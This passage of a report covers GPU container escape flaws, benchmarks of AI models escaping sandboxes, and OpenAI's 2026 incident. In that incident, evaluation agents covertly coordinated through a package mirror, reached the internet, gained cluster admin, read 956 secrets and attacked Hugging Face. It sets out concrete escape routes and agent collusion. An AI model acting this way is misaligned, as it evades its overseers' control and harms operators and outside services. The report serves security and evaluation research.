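At another of these companies, customers monitored their machines on a dashboard that showed each of them only their own data. The dashboard fetched the data with a key that could read every customer's, and restricted only what it displayed. Nanos and colleagues queried the service directly with this key, which it accepted as valid, and saw records belonging to banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency.

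## The NVIDIA Container Toolkit: one flaw under many GPU services

In September 2024, Wiz disclosed a way to break out of a container on any platform that relied on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a common set of open-source programs that gives containers access to NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Wiz's reports on Replicate and SAP that year did not involve such an escape. AI models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and most of the GPUs that AI companies use come from NVIDIA.

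Wiz found the flaw while looking into whether running different customers' containers on the same GPU, as AI providers did, could expose one customer's models, prompts or datasets to another. Its researchers set that question aside when they saw how much the toolkit did with customer-supplied files on the host (the machine running the containers).

### What the toolkit does before a container starts

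To use a GPU, a program in a container needs access to the device and to NVIDIA libraries that work with the driver, the kernel software that operates the GPU. The customer often can't put the right libraries in the container image because they depend on the driver version on the provider's machine. The toolkit adds them while the container is starting.

According to Wiz, the ordinary container software first prepares the customer's files and begins to set up the container's restricted view of the machine. It then calls the toolkit, which attaches the GPU and the libraries. The container software finishes applying the security restrictions only after the toolkit has run, and then starts the customer's program.

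The toolkit handles untrusted files with high privileges on the host, while some of the container's defences are still inactive. If it mishandles a file name or a setting, an attacker can gain access to the host before any code in the container runs. The attacker only needs to get the platform to run an image, a service that many AI providers sell.

### The flaws from 2024 to 2026

The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, is a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which something can change after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The toolkit checked that certain library files were inside the container, but a malicious image could redirect it to the host's files before it attached them. This gave the container read access to the host's entire file system. The researchers could then send commands to the host's container software, which they used to start a privileged container that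 controlled the machine.

Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix 25 days later. NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024). The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 8.3, according to CERT.dk's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), mainly because it considered the attack harder to carry out. Both scores are based on the assumption that someone other than the attacker must take part, for example by running the image. A hosting platform runs every customer's image automatically, so both scores probably understate the danger there.

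The fix was incomplete. Wiz says that NVIDIA's own security team noticed this, and at least two outsiders also found the gap. Yupeng (2025), writing from a Huawei address, described it in *CVE-2025-23359*, and the security company Trend Micro described it in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. NVIDIA published the remaining flaw as CVE-2025-23359 in February 2025, about four and a half months after the first fix. During that time, operators who had updated promptly were still vulnerable, and most had no way of knowing.

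NVIDIA's second fix disabled the risky operation by default, so the toolkit no longer attaches the compatibility libraries that come in a customer's image, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). These libraries let programs built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, run on an older driver. Because some customers depend on them, NVIDIA kept a setting that restores the old behaviour, with a warning that it also removes the protection.

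In May 2025 Wiz reported another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, through the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest. Wiz named both the flaw and its write-up *NVIDIAScape*. NVIDIA classes the flaw as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for code to load in a place an attacker can control. While a container is being created, the toolkit runs small helper programs on the host. One of them inherited settings from the customer's image, and those settings could make it load the customer's code with full privileges on the host. NVIDIA published a fix in July, 59 days after the flaw was reported. Operators who could not update immediately could turn the helper off.

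That helper supported the same compatibility feature that NVIDIA had restricted in February. Judging by the version numbers in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), NVIDIA appears to have extended the helper to the toolkit's ordinary mode in version 1.17.5, soon after version 1.17.4 had removed the older way of providing the feature. If so, replacing one dangerous mechanism exposed more operators to another. Operators using the Container Device Interface, a standard way of requesting devices for containers, avoided the first two flaws, but on versions before 1.17.5 they were the only ones exposed to NVIDIAScape.

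Another time-of-check to time-of-use error, CVE-2026-24260, appeared in July 2026. In its record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), NVIDIA says only that an attacker might run code, gain privileges and alter data. The Linux company Red Hat offers no workaround in its own *CVE-2026-24260*, so its customers have to update. The table gives NVIDIA's scores and the affected versions, including those of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters.

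| Flaw | Class of error | Score | Toolkit versions affected | Toolkit version with the fix | GPU Operator versions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Time of check to time of use | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 (incomplete) | Up to 24.6.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Time of check to time of use | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | Up to 24.9.1 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | Untrusted search path | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | Up to 25.3.0 |
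| CVE-2026-24260 | Time of check to time of use | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Up to 26.3.1 |

Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected by NVIDIAScape, but NVIDIA does not. NVIDIA is more likely to be right, because Wiz's own repair instructions are for versions before 25.3.1.

### What the host held for other tenants

An attacker who controls a host can read and change the work of every customer on it, and may find credentials there for other systems. Wiz found that CVE-2024-0132 could be exploited at several cloud providers, and that at some of them an attacker could use it to fully compromise a Kubernetes cluster shared by many customers.

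Ben-Sasson and Riancho named two of the affected providers, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz used this flaw when it returned to Replicate, where the node held the password to the central queue of customers' requests. At DigitalOcean, whose Paperspace service runs customers' AI workloads, the node held Kubernetes credentials that worked across a cluster of more than 700 nodes. According to the researchers, these gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. The example in their slides is a pod running Riancho's own test image, so it shows how far the credentials reached but not that anyone opened another customer's data.

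NVIDIA could fix only the toolkit. If the credentials Replicate and DigitalOcean kept on their nodes had carried fewer permissions, the same escape would still have been serious, but it would have exposed only the customers on one node.

### Why so many providers had the same flaw

Replicate, SAP and Hugging Face had each made their own configuration mistakes, so an attacker had to study each platform separately. The toolkit's flaws were in software that all NVIDIA-based providers were likely to have. The toolkit is NVIDIA's supported way of giving containers access to GPUs, it comes preinstalled in many AI platforms and virtual machine images, and the GPU Operator deploys it automatically. A provider would have to do a lot of work to write a replacement, which might well be less secure.

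Wiz estimated that CVE-2024-0132 affected over 35% of cloud environments. Its estimate for NVIDIAScape was 37%, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. These figures are a poor guide to how many customers were in danger from one another, because they include companies that run only their own images. To attack one of those companies, someone would first have to trick an employee into running a malicious image or tamper with an image the company already uses. If a provider accepts images from anyone, the attacker can submit a malicious one directly.

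A shared component also means that one flaw can expose several providers at once. Suppose a company runs copies of a service at two GPU providers so that a break-in at one leaves the other intact. If both providers run the same version of the toolkit, an attacker with a working exploit can probably use it against both. The second provider still protects the company against mistakes particular to the first, such as a badly secured registry.

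On the other hand, one patch from NVIDIA can protect every provider, and a widely used component gets more scrutiny than one provider's private code. Wiz withheld the technical details of the first flaw for months so that NVIDIA and the cloud providers could fix it. But the incomplete patch also went to every provider, and each had to install the later one.

### What a virtual machine would have contained

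gVisor, the second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, was not enough. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could bring the host's files into a gVisor sandbox, although the last step to controlling the host needed changes on some versions of Linux. The toolkit attached the files from outside the sandbox, so the attacker did not have to defeat gVisor's kernel first. Ben-Sasson and Riancho nevertheless recommend gVisor as well as virtualisation, which is sensible, since gVisor still protects against many flaws in the Linux kernel.

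Running the toolkit and each customer's container inside a separate virtual machine for that customer would have contained all three flaws from 2024 and 2025. An attacker who escaped the container would control the customer's virtual machine, but would need another flaw to reach the physical machine.

Many cloud nodes are already virtual machines, but this doesn't protect customers whose containers share a node, because an attacker who escapes one container is then inside the same virtual machine as the others. A virtual machine also doesn't protect a shared service, such as Replicate's queue, if the virtual machine contains the password to that service.

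A virtual machine also needs access to the GPU. A provider can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The driver then usually runs inside that machine, so a flaw in it initially exposes only that customer. Alternatively, the provider can use NVIDIA's vGPU software to share one GPU among several virtual machines, but this puts another complicated piece of NVIDIA software on the host. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed a critical flaw in vGPU in September 2026.

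### The case for containers on GPU machines

Cost is the providers' best argument for sharing GPUs between customers. Suppose ten customers each need a GPU 5% of the time. Giving each customer their own means buying ten GPUs and leaving them idle 95% of the time. A single shared GPU could handle all of their work and still be idle half the time, although customers would sometimes have to wait. Containers make sharing easy because they can all use the driver already running on the machine.

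Containers also start faster, since a virtual machine has to boot its own kernel and prepare the GPU. This matters for short jobs on small models. With a large model, the provider has to load many gigabytes of weights either way, which may take longer than booting. A virtual machine with a whole GPU assigned to it has nearly the same access to the device as a container, so direct access is a weaker reason to choose containers.

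Amazon built its Firecracker microVMs for other workloads, and the original design left out PCI, the connection a machine normally uses to communicate with its GPU. Providers that wanted GPUs in virtual machines therefore had to use a larger virtual machine monitor or do their own engineering.

These are good reasons to use containers for a company's own jobs. They are less convincing for running images from strangers, because the savings come from putting several customers on one machine, and those customers bear much of the risk. A provider could get part of the savings by sharing each GPU only among one customer's jobs, or by giving each customer a whole GPU for a short period and clearing it between customers.

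### Driver flaws and the NHN Cloud breach of 2026

Updating the toolkit does not protect the GPU driver. A program in a container sends requests to the driver, which is part of the host's kernel, so a serious driver flaw can give an attacker control of the host even if the toolkit works correctly. NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin listed 98 driver flaws, 63 of them high in severity, according to Security NEXT. Many of these may be useless to an attacker inside a container, but a provider has to assess or patch all of them.

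Isolation can also fail in the hardware. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that gained full control of a host through the memory of a workstation GPU. Rowhammer attacks access some memory cells so often that the contents of neighbouring cells change. This one worked despite error correction, which is supposed to repair such changes. GPUs for the largest models mostly use a different type of memory, so the result may not apply to them.

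The most serious case of 2026 was a real intrusion at NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center. On 6 December the company disclosed that attackers had exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers at its site in Gwangju. They reached a container, and malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Some customers' virtual servers had also communicated with outside addresses, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026).

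NHN Cloud recorded the first attempt on 29 November. When it published its notice, it had not confirmed any leak of personal data, and it did not name the flaws. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) points to five high-severity driver flaws from the September bulletin, but nobody has established that the attackers used them.

The company also disabled the API of a compromised management tool, so the attackers may have reached the hypervisors by sending commands through that tool, without breaking the virtualisation layer. If so, giving each customer a separate virtual machine would not have stopped them unless NHN Cloud had also blocked customers' containers from accessing the tool.

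## SandboxEscapeBench: measuring whether models can leave a container

Human researchers found most of the flaws described so far. A model under evaluation already has a shell inside the container, so evaluators need to know whether it could find and use such flaws itself. In 2024, during a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model, the target container failed to start, and the model found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the host's container-management interface. It used that interface to read protected files, as OpenAI (2024) disclosed in the model's system card.

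*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark designed to measure systematically whether models can escape a container. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They released the benchmark in March 2026 and revised the paper within months because a new model had solved every public task.

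### A container inside a virtual machine

Each task hides a short piece of text, called a flag, in a file on the host, outside the container. The model gets a shell in the container and has to submit the flag. The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out, but not which flaw they have planted.

The host is a virtual machine. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, creates it, places the flag in it and starts the container inside it. The model runs on its provider's servers, and Inspect passes its commands to the container. "Escape" here therefore means that the model's commands take effect outside the container, while its weights stay on the provider's servers.

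After a successful escape from the container, the model's commands are still confined to a virtual machine, which the researchers can throw away. This makes the test much safer than asking a model to break out onto a real host. The container and the virtual machine are largely independent boundaries, so escaping one doesn't normally mean escaping the other, but this protection lasts only as long as the model can't find a flaw in the virtualisation layer.

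### Eighteen known weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks. Eight involve the container runtime (the software that creates and starts containers) and its settings, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes orchestration. For ten of the tasks, the researchers installed software with a published flaw, dating from 2016 to 2024, that operators can fix by updating. The other eight give the container too much power, for example by making it privileged, sharing a sensitive host folder with it, or giving its service account too many permissions.

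A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a professional familiar with container escapes. Level 1 tasks contain an obvious misconfiguration and should take less than ten minutes. Level 3 tasks require knowledge of a particular flaw or several steps, and take between half an hour and two hours. Level 5 tasks involve kernel flaws or complicated runtime flaws and take one to two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently. One agreed with the original rating on 11 of the 18 tasks and the other on 10, and neither differed from it by more than two levels on any task.

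### The first results

Marchand and colleagues ran nine models five times on each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in every trial at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, each escaped in 40% of trials, with a 95% interval of 26% to 56%. They report no successes at levels 4 and 5.

The 40% is an average over seven level 3 tasks with very different results. Both models solved the same three in at least four trials out of five, and neither ever solved the other four. The interval treats all the trials as independent, so it probably understates how uncertain the result would be for a new level 3 flaw.

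The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. After no successes in *n* trials, the upper end of the researchers' confidence interval is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84). GPT-5 had no successes in ten trials at level 4, so its true success rate there could have been as high as 28%.

Many runs cost about a dollar each, so an attacker can afford to try repeatedly. If a model has a 20% chance of exploiting a particular flaw in one run, and the runs are independent, five runs give it a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of percentage points. This trend is an average over many tasks. On a single task, a model may fail at every budget below some threshold and then succeed, so an evaluator who stops at a small budget can easily mistake those failures for inability.

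The researchers also ran a version in which they told the model what the flaw was. Below 100,000 tokens, this hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a lot, so finding the flaw seems to have been the main obstacle early on. With larger budgets, it still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

A model that is able to escape may still score low. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of trials, while the older GPT-5 escaped in about half. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but their transcripts suggest that it was reluctant to try. It stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and messages that looked like refusals appeared in about 46% of all its runs. Operators can't rely on this reluctance to contain a model, since a different prompt might remove it.

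### Newer models and a larger budget

For the revised paper, the researchers tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They raised the budget to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 84% of trials. The table gives success rates from the revised paper, with 95% intervals in brackets.

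| Level | Tasks | GPT-5 (2.5 million tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5 million) | GPT-5.4 Pro (100 million) | Claude Mythos Preview (100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100% (80–100) | 100% (80–100) | 100% (80–100) | 100% (80–100) |
| 2 | 3 | 100% (80–100) | 100% (77–100) | 100% (76–100) | 100% (80–100) |
| 3 | 7 | 41% (26–58) | 41% (26–58) | 71% (55–84) | 86% (71–94) |
| 4 | 2 | 0% (0–28) | 0% (0–32) | 0% (0–28) | 30% (11–60) |
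| 5 | 3 | 0% (0–20) | 14% (4–40) | 47% (25–70) | 87% (62–96) |
| All | 18 | 49% (39–60) | 52% (42–63) | 68% (57–77) | 84% (76–91) |

The level 3 figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are 41% here, apparently because the revised tables leave out one unfinished trial for each. The level 5 figure for Opus 4.5 is 14%, or two successes in 14 trials, but the text still reports no successes at that level. The counts may differ because both successes were on a task where Opus 4.5 had at some point found a route the researchers did not intend.

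Because the token budgets differ, the rise from about 50% to 84% does not show how much the models improved. Comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.4 Pro is fairer because both had 100 million tokens, and the gap between them is still 16 percentage points.

The difficulty scale predicts newer models' results poorly. GPT-5.4 Pro never solved a level 4 task but succeeded in almost half its level 5 trials, and Mythos Preview did nearly three times as well at level 5 as at level 4. Level 4 has only two tasks, both in Kubernetes, and they may suit models badly. The level 5 flaws are also old and well documented, so models may have read about them in training. If so, the benchmark is partly a test of memory, though the same knowledge would help a real intruder on an unpatched machine.

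In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview broke the sandbox while attempting an exploit and left it unresponsive. The researchers count these as failures, reasoning that in real use a crash would stop the agent and draw attention. This is reasonable for measuring escape, but a crash can still do damage. In 18 of the 75 crashed runs across the newer models, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, which on a shared node would have taken down other customers' work too.

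Anthropic's model saturated the public tasks less than two months after their release, so they are now of little use for measuring stronger models. According to its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, AISI keeps a private test set. Tests of a related skill, turning known flaws into working exploits, suggest that progress has continued. On one of these tests, ExploitGym, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.3%.

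### Unplanned routes in the researchers' own environment

While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had reached the flag in four unintended ways. In two of these, the model logged in to the virtual machine over the network without breaking the container. The container could reach the virtual machine's login service, and the virtual machine still had the default credentials of the software that created it. One model guessed the default password, and another used the default key, which was public. The researchers turned off password logins and had the software generate a new key for each machine.

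In the other two cases, models exploited a published kernel flaw other than the one the task was meant to test. The researchers closed one route by removing the vulnerable feature from the kernel and the other by removing a permission from the container.

AISI concludes that gaps "creep into container setups" even when security-conscious teams design them. The default credentials are good evidence for this, because sandboxing specialists built an environment meant to have one known way out and left a second one open. As at SAP, the intruder needed only a reachable service and a working login. The kernel cases are weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately installed kernels several years out of date, and an ordinary operator would have removed both flaws by updating.

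### Unknown flaws and the outer virtual machine

Every task uses a published flaw or a known misconfiguration, so the benchmark does not measure whether a model can escape from a fully updated, correctly configured container. It also doesn't test gVisor or microVMs, the stronger designs that large hosting companies tend to use. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark to argue that existing isolation is insufficient, but on its own the benchmark supports a narrower claim, that models can exploit mistakes operators commonly make. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating ordinary Docker containers as insufficient by default, citing the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises using virtual machines as a minimum, with containers inside them.

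A test from August 2026 suggests that an ordinary virtual machine may not be enough either. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how an engineer asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine that used the general-purpose monitor QEMU. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although in the first the model only crashed the host while trying to exploit a recently disclosed kernel flaw. After the engineer updated the kernel, the model escaped through flaws that the Linux distribution had not yet fixed. He then rebuilt QEMU and its networking library from the latest source code, and over about 12 hours the model found a way out that combined one known flaw with three unknown ones.

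The same model crashed a host running Firecracker but did not escape. This is expected given Firecracker's much smaller codebase, although Trail of Bits warns that the model might have escaped with more time.

The test involved one machine and one tester, and it gave the model some advantages. The engineer started the agent on the host, outside the virtual machine, so it could inspect the system it was attacking and learn more than an agent confined from the start would. He had also turned off the host's protections against processor flaws, though the model could not reliably exploit this. Even so, the result matters for nested tests, because evaluators can run SandboxEscapeBench with QEMU as the outer layer. QEMU was probably adequate for the models of 2025. For a model that can find new flaws in QEMU, evaluators need a stronger outer boundary, and they should assume that the machine beneath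 it could be compromised.

### Whether a model would try

In SandboxEscapeBench, models are told to escape and permitted to do so, and nobody monitors for intrusions. The benchmark therefore measures whether models can escape, but not whether monitoring would catch them or whether they would try to escape during ordinary work. There is some evidence on the last point. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that in its other hacking tests, models sometimes attacked systems outside the task unprompted, including the one they were running on. In 2026, OpenAI's agents also left their sandbox during a test without being asked to.

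*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test Anthropic built to measure this tendency. Siren gives a model a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful outside it, such as a file or a password. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 kinds of weakened sandbox, including gVisor and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency but never ask the model to leave or authorise it to use anything outside. Like Marchand and colleagues, Anthropic runs the weak sandboxes inside a stronger one.

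Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They then used what they found without reasonable authorisation in 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96% when the model was told what kind of sandbox it was in, what it was allowed to access, and that it should stop and report when it lacked permission.

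A company measured these rates on its own models, in scenarios it designed to be tempting and without the safeguards in its products, so they do not predict how often agents leave real sandboxes. Multiplying them by the success rates from SandboxEscapeBench would not predict this either, because a model that readily escapes when it is easy may not spend 12 hours looking for a new kernel flaw, and neither test measures how many would.

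## OpenAI's evaluation sandboxes in 2026: a package server as the way out

OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes several times between May and July 2026, mainly through the package mirror they used to install software. In early July the company closed the routes it knew about and restarted its tests. Within hours, agents were on the internet again, and a few days later the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

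### One mirror for every sandbox

OpenAI ran each training or evaluation job in its own container. The agent usually had a shell and could run Python, and OpenAI set network access separately for each kind of job. Some jobs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, a service that applied central rules to what they fetched. Agents installed software packages through JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted inside its research environment. Many jobs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

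In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated", which was a fair description for direct connections. On 9 July two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine hosting their containers. When the second tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead.

Like any package mirror, Artifactory needed internet access, so the firewall had to let it connect. An agent that could use server-side request forgery to control which addresses Artifactory contacted therefore had an internet connection. This made Artifactory's request handling in effect part of OpenAI's firewall, although JFrog sells the product for managing packages.

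Isolation between sandboxes also depended on the mirror. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity. Agents in separate containers could therefore communicate once one could write something there that another could read.

### From a note in May to an outage in July

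On 8 May, an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files, but it had no internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed, but wrote a file to the server while trying. Four days later, another agent whose task was missing a file left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because the shared credential allowed them to write to the server.

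On 26 May, agents used server-side request forgery and information from the message board to reach the internet through Artifactory. The same day, agents in an unrelated job used WebCache and user tokens they had found in public to set up a relay program on Hugging Face Spaces. Agents had now turned both permitted services into general internet access, though OpenAI has found no link between the relay and the July attack. Around this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

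OpenAI kept training models in this environment. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June, apparently the one that later drove most of the attack. That model could read what earlier models had left on the mirror.

On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym became administrators of Artifactory. ExploitGym's tasks require an agent to exploit a particular vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a flag as proof. The shared credential gave the agents ordinary access, and they used a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to gain administrator access. They created accounts for themselves and installed plug-ins that ran commands on the server.

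The next day, a monitoring tool flagged something in the research environment that was scanning the network for services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. One possible reason is that network scanning looks fairly normal in a hacking test, so it is hard to tell an agent doing its task from one attacking the systems around it.

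The agents kept their access for another eight days. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Responders then found the extra accounts and plug-ins, and took the server offline.

### What the repair closed and what it missed

By 6 July OpenAI had rebuilt the server, which erased the messages. It had also removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable token function, limited the kinds of requests agents could send, and reported the flaw to JFrog. These measures were effective against the routes OpenAI knew about, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed that day. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

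Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC, and agents reached a public website shortly after midnight.

The rebuilt mirror still accepted requests from sandboxes and still had internet access, so agents only needed a new way to control where it sent requests. It also let them create directories without logging in. They began writing messages in the directory names, so they still had shared storage after the shared credential was removed.

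The repair also left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained the persistent model while the message board and the internet route were available. It later found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind this model, and that some tasks had rewarded the probing. Erasing the notes could not undo that training. A company that finds a vulnerability in a training sandbox probably has to examine the models it trained there as well as the sandbox.

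OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between agents meant. Another team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June, but the information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart. They handled what looked like an ordinary server break-in by closing the flaw and removing the intruder's accounts. To restart safely, they also needed to know whether the sandboxes were isolated from each other and from the internet.

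JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) instead argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days. The events support this only weakly, because agents got through the server again about two days after the repair, using flaws for which no patch existed. JFrog's advice to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can reach, including a leftover upload credential, seems more useful.

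The table lists the main Artifactory flaws that agents used, with the measures OpenAI or JFrog took against each.

| First successful use | Class of flaw | What agents gained | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Server-side request forgery | Internet access through the mirror | OpenAI restricted the requests agents could send |
| 26 June | Failure to reject a token with an invalid signature | Administrator access, and later the ability to run commands on the server | OpenAI blocked the token function and removed the shared credential |
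| 8 July | Server-side request forgery by other routes | Internet access again | OpenAI cut sandboxes off from Artifactory after 19 July |
| 9 July | Confusion over which image a cached name refers to (CVE-2026-66384) | The ability to replace a trusted container image in the cache | JFrog released fixed versions |
| 13 July | Unsafe loading of Ruby packages | Commands on the server, and its signing key | OpenAI blocked the route on 20 July and removed Artifactory from the sandbox platform |

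The flaw of 13 July resembles the danger in pickle files, because the server rebuilt objects from a package before checking that they were safe. The flaw of 9 July gave agents the kind of access Wiz had found in Hugging Face's image registry in 2024. The agents replaced an image used in a hacking benchmark with their own, but OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the replacement. AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)* lists 7.146.35 and 7.161.16 as the fixed versions.

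INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) describes another Artifactory flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that lets an attacker gain privileges through weak authentication. This may be the June flaw, but the description is too general to confirm this. Other companies that use Artifactory also have reason to update. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting a later flaw, CVE-2026-82329.

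### A Modal customer's application as a relay

Artifactory was an awkward way to use the internet because agents could send only the requests they could get it to make. Hugging Face also rejected some of these requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. On 9 July, an agent looking for ExploitGym solutions found a more convenient connection.

Somebody else was running this application on Modal, a cloud platform that rents out computing power. It hosted CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, and was meant to compile and run code that users submitted. Its owner had put it on the public internet without requiring a login. The agent gained a root shell in the application's container, and other agents then used it to forward requests, query outside services and attack Hugging Face.

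Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the company's "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents' code stayed inside that one customer's container, and no other customer's work was affected. Modal's chief technology officer had said much the same in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). This is the company's own account, but OpenAI's investigation supports it. The agents also had little reason to attack Modal's isolation, because the container already had the ordinary internet connection they needed.

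This kind of isolation protects Modal and its other customers, but protecting the rest of the internet from code inside the container requires limits on outgoing traffic. Modal says it gives customers tools to set such limits and that public access without a login is never the default. It recommends that customers require a login and allow only the outgoing connections an application needs. Either measure would have made this application much less useful as a relay.

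Agents also used a leaked credential to store files in an account on the platform of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. According to OpenAI's July statement, as updated a week later, agents used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident.

### From the mirror to control of a cluster

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July they had copied Artifactory's signing key, a secret used to issue identity tokens that other systems accept. Anyone with the key can create a new administrator token at any time, so deleting the intruder's accounts does not end the access. Agents left the key and code for using it in a part of the mirror's cache that anyone in the environment could read. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found them during a separate evaluation and used them to regain administrator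 access.

Artifactory ran in a container on a node in OpenAI's cluster. Agents that could run commands in that container noticed that the node's kernel had a recently published flaw. They downloaded an exploit for it, adapted it and gained root access to the node. According to OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Willison quotes, the agents then got cloud credentials from the instance metadata service, exploited service accounts with too many permissions, and became administrators of the whole cluster.

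By then the agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. They also created a privileged pod and opened public connections that may have exposed part of the research platform to the internet. According to the event log in OpenAI's report, agents read the secrets more than an hour before agents gained root access to the node, so they were probably following several routes at once.

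The escape started in the mirror's container, so a microVM around each agent would not have been enough to prevent it. Agents could already run commands in that container, so it needed isolation at least as strong as the agents' own. Its node also needed an updated kernel and no route to powerful credentials. OpenAI had treated Artifactory as supporting infrastructure, as most companies would treat a package server.

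OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day about unusual requests involving Artifactory's cloud identities. Over the next five and a half hours, the agents read the secrets, took over the node and created the privileged pod. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Over the following hours, they removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

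OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

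### How many agents took part

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were running the persistent internal model, and the rest were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

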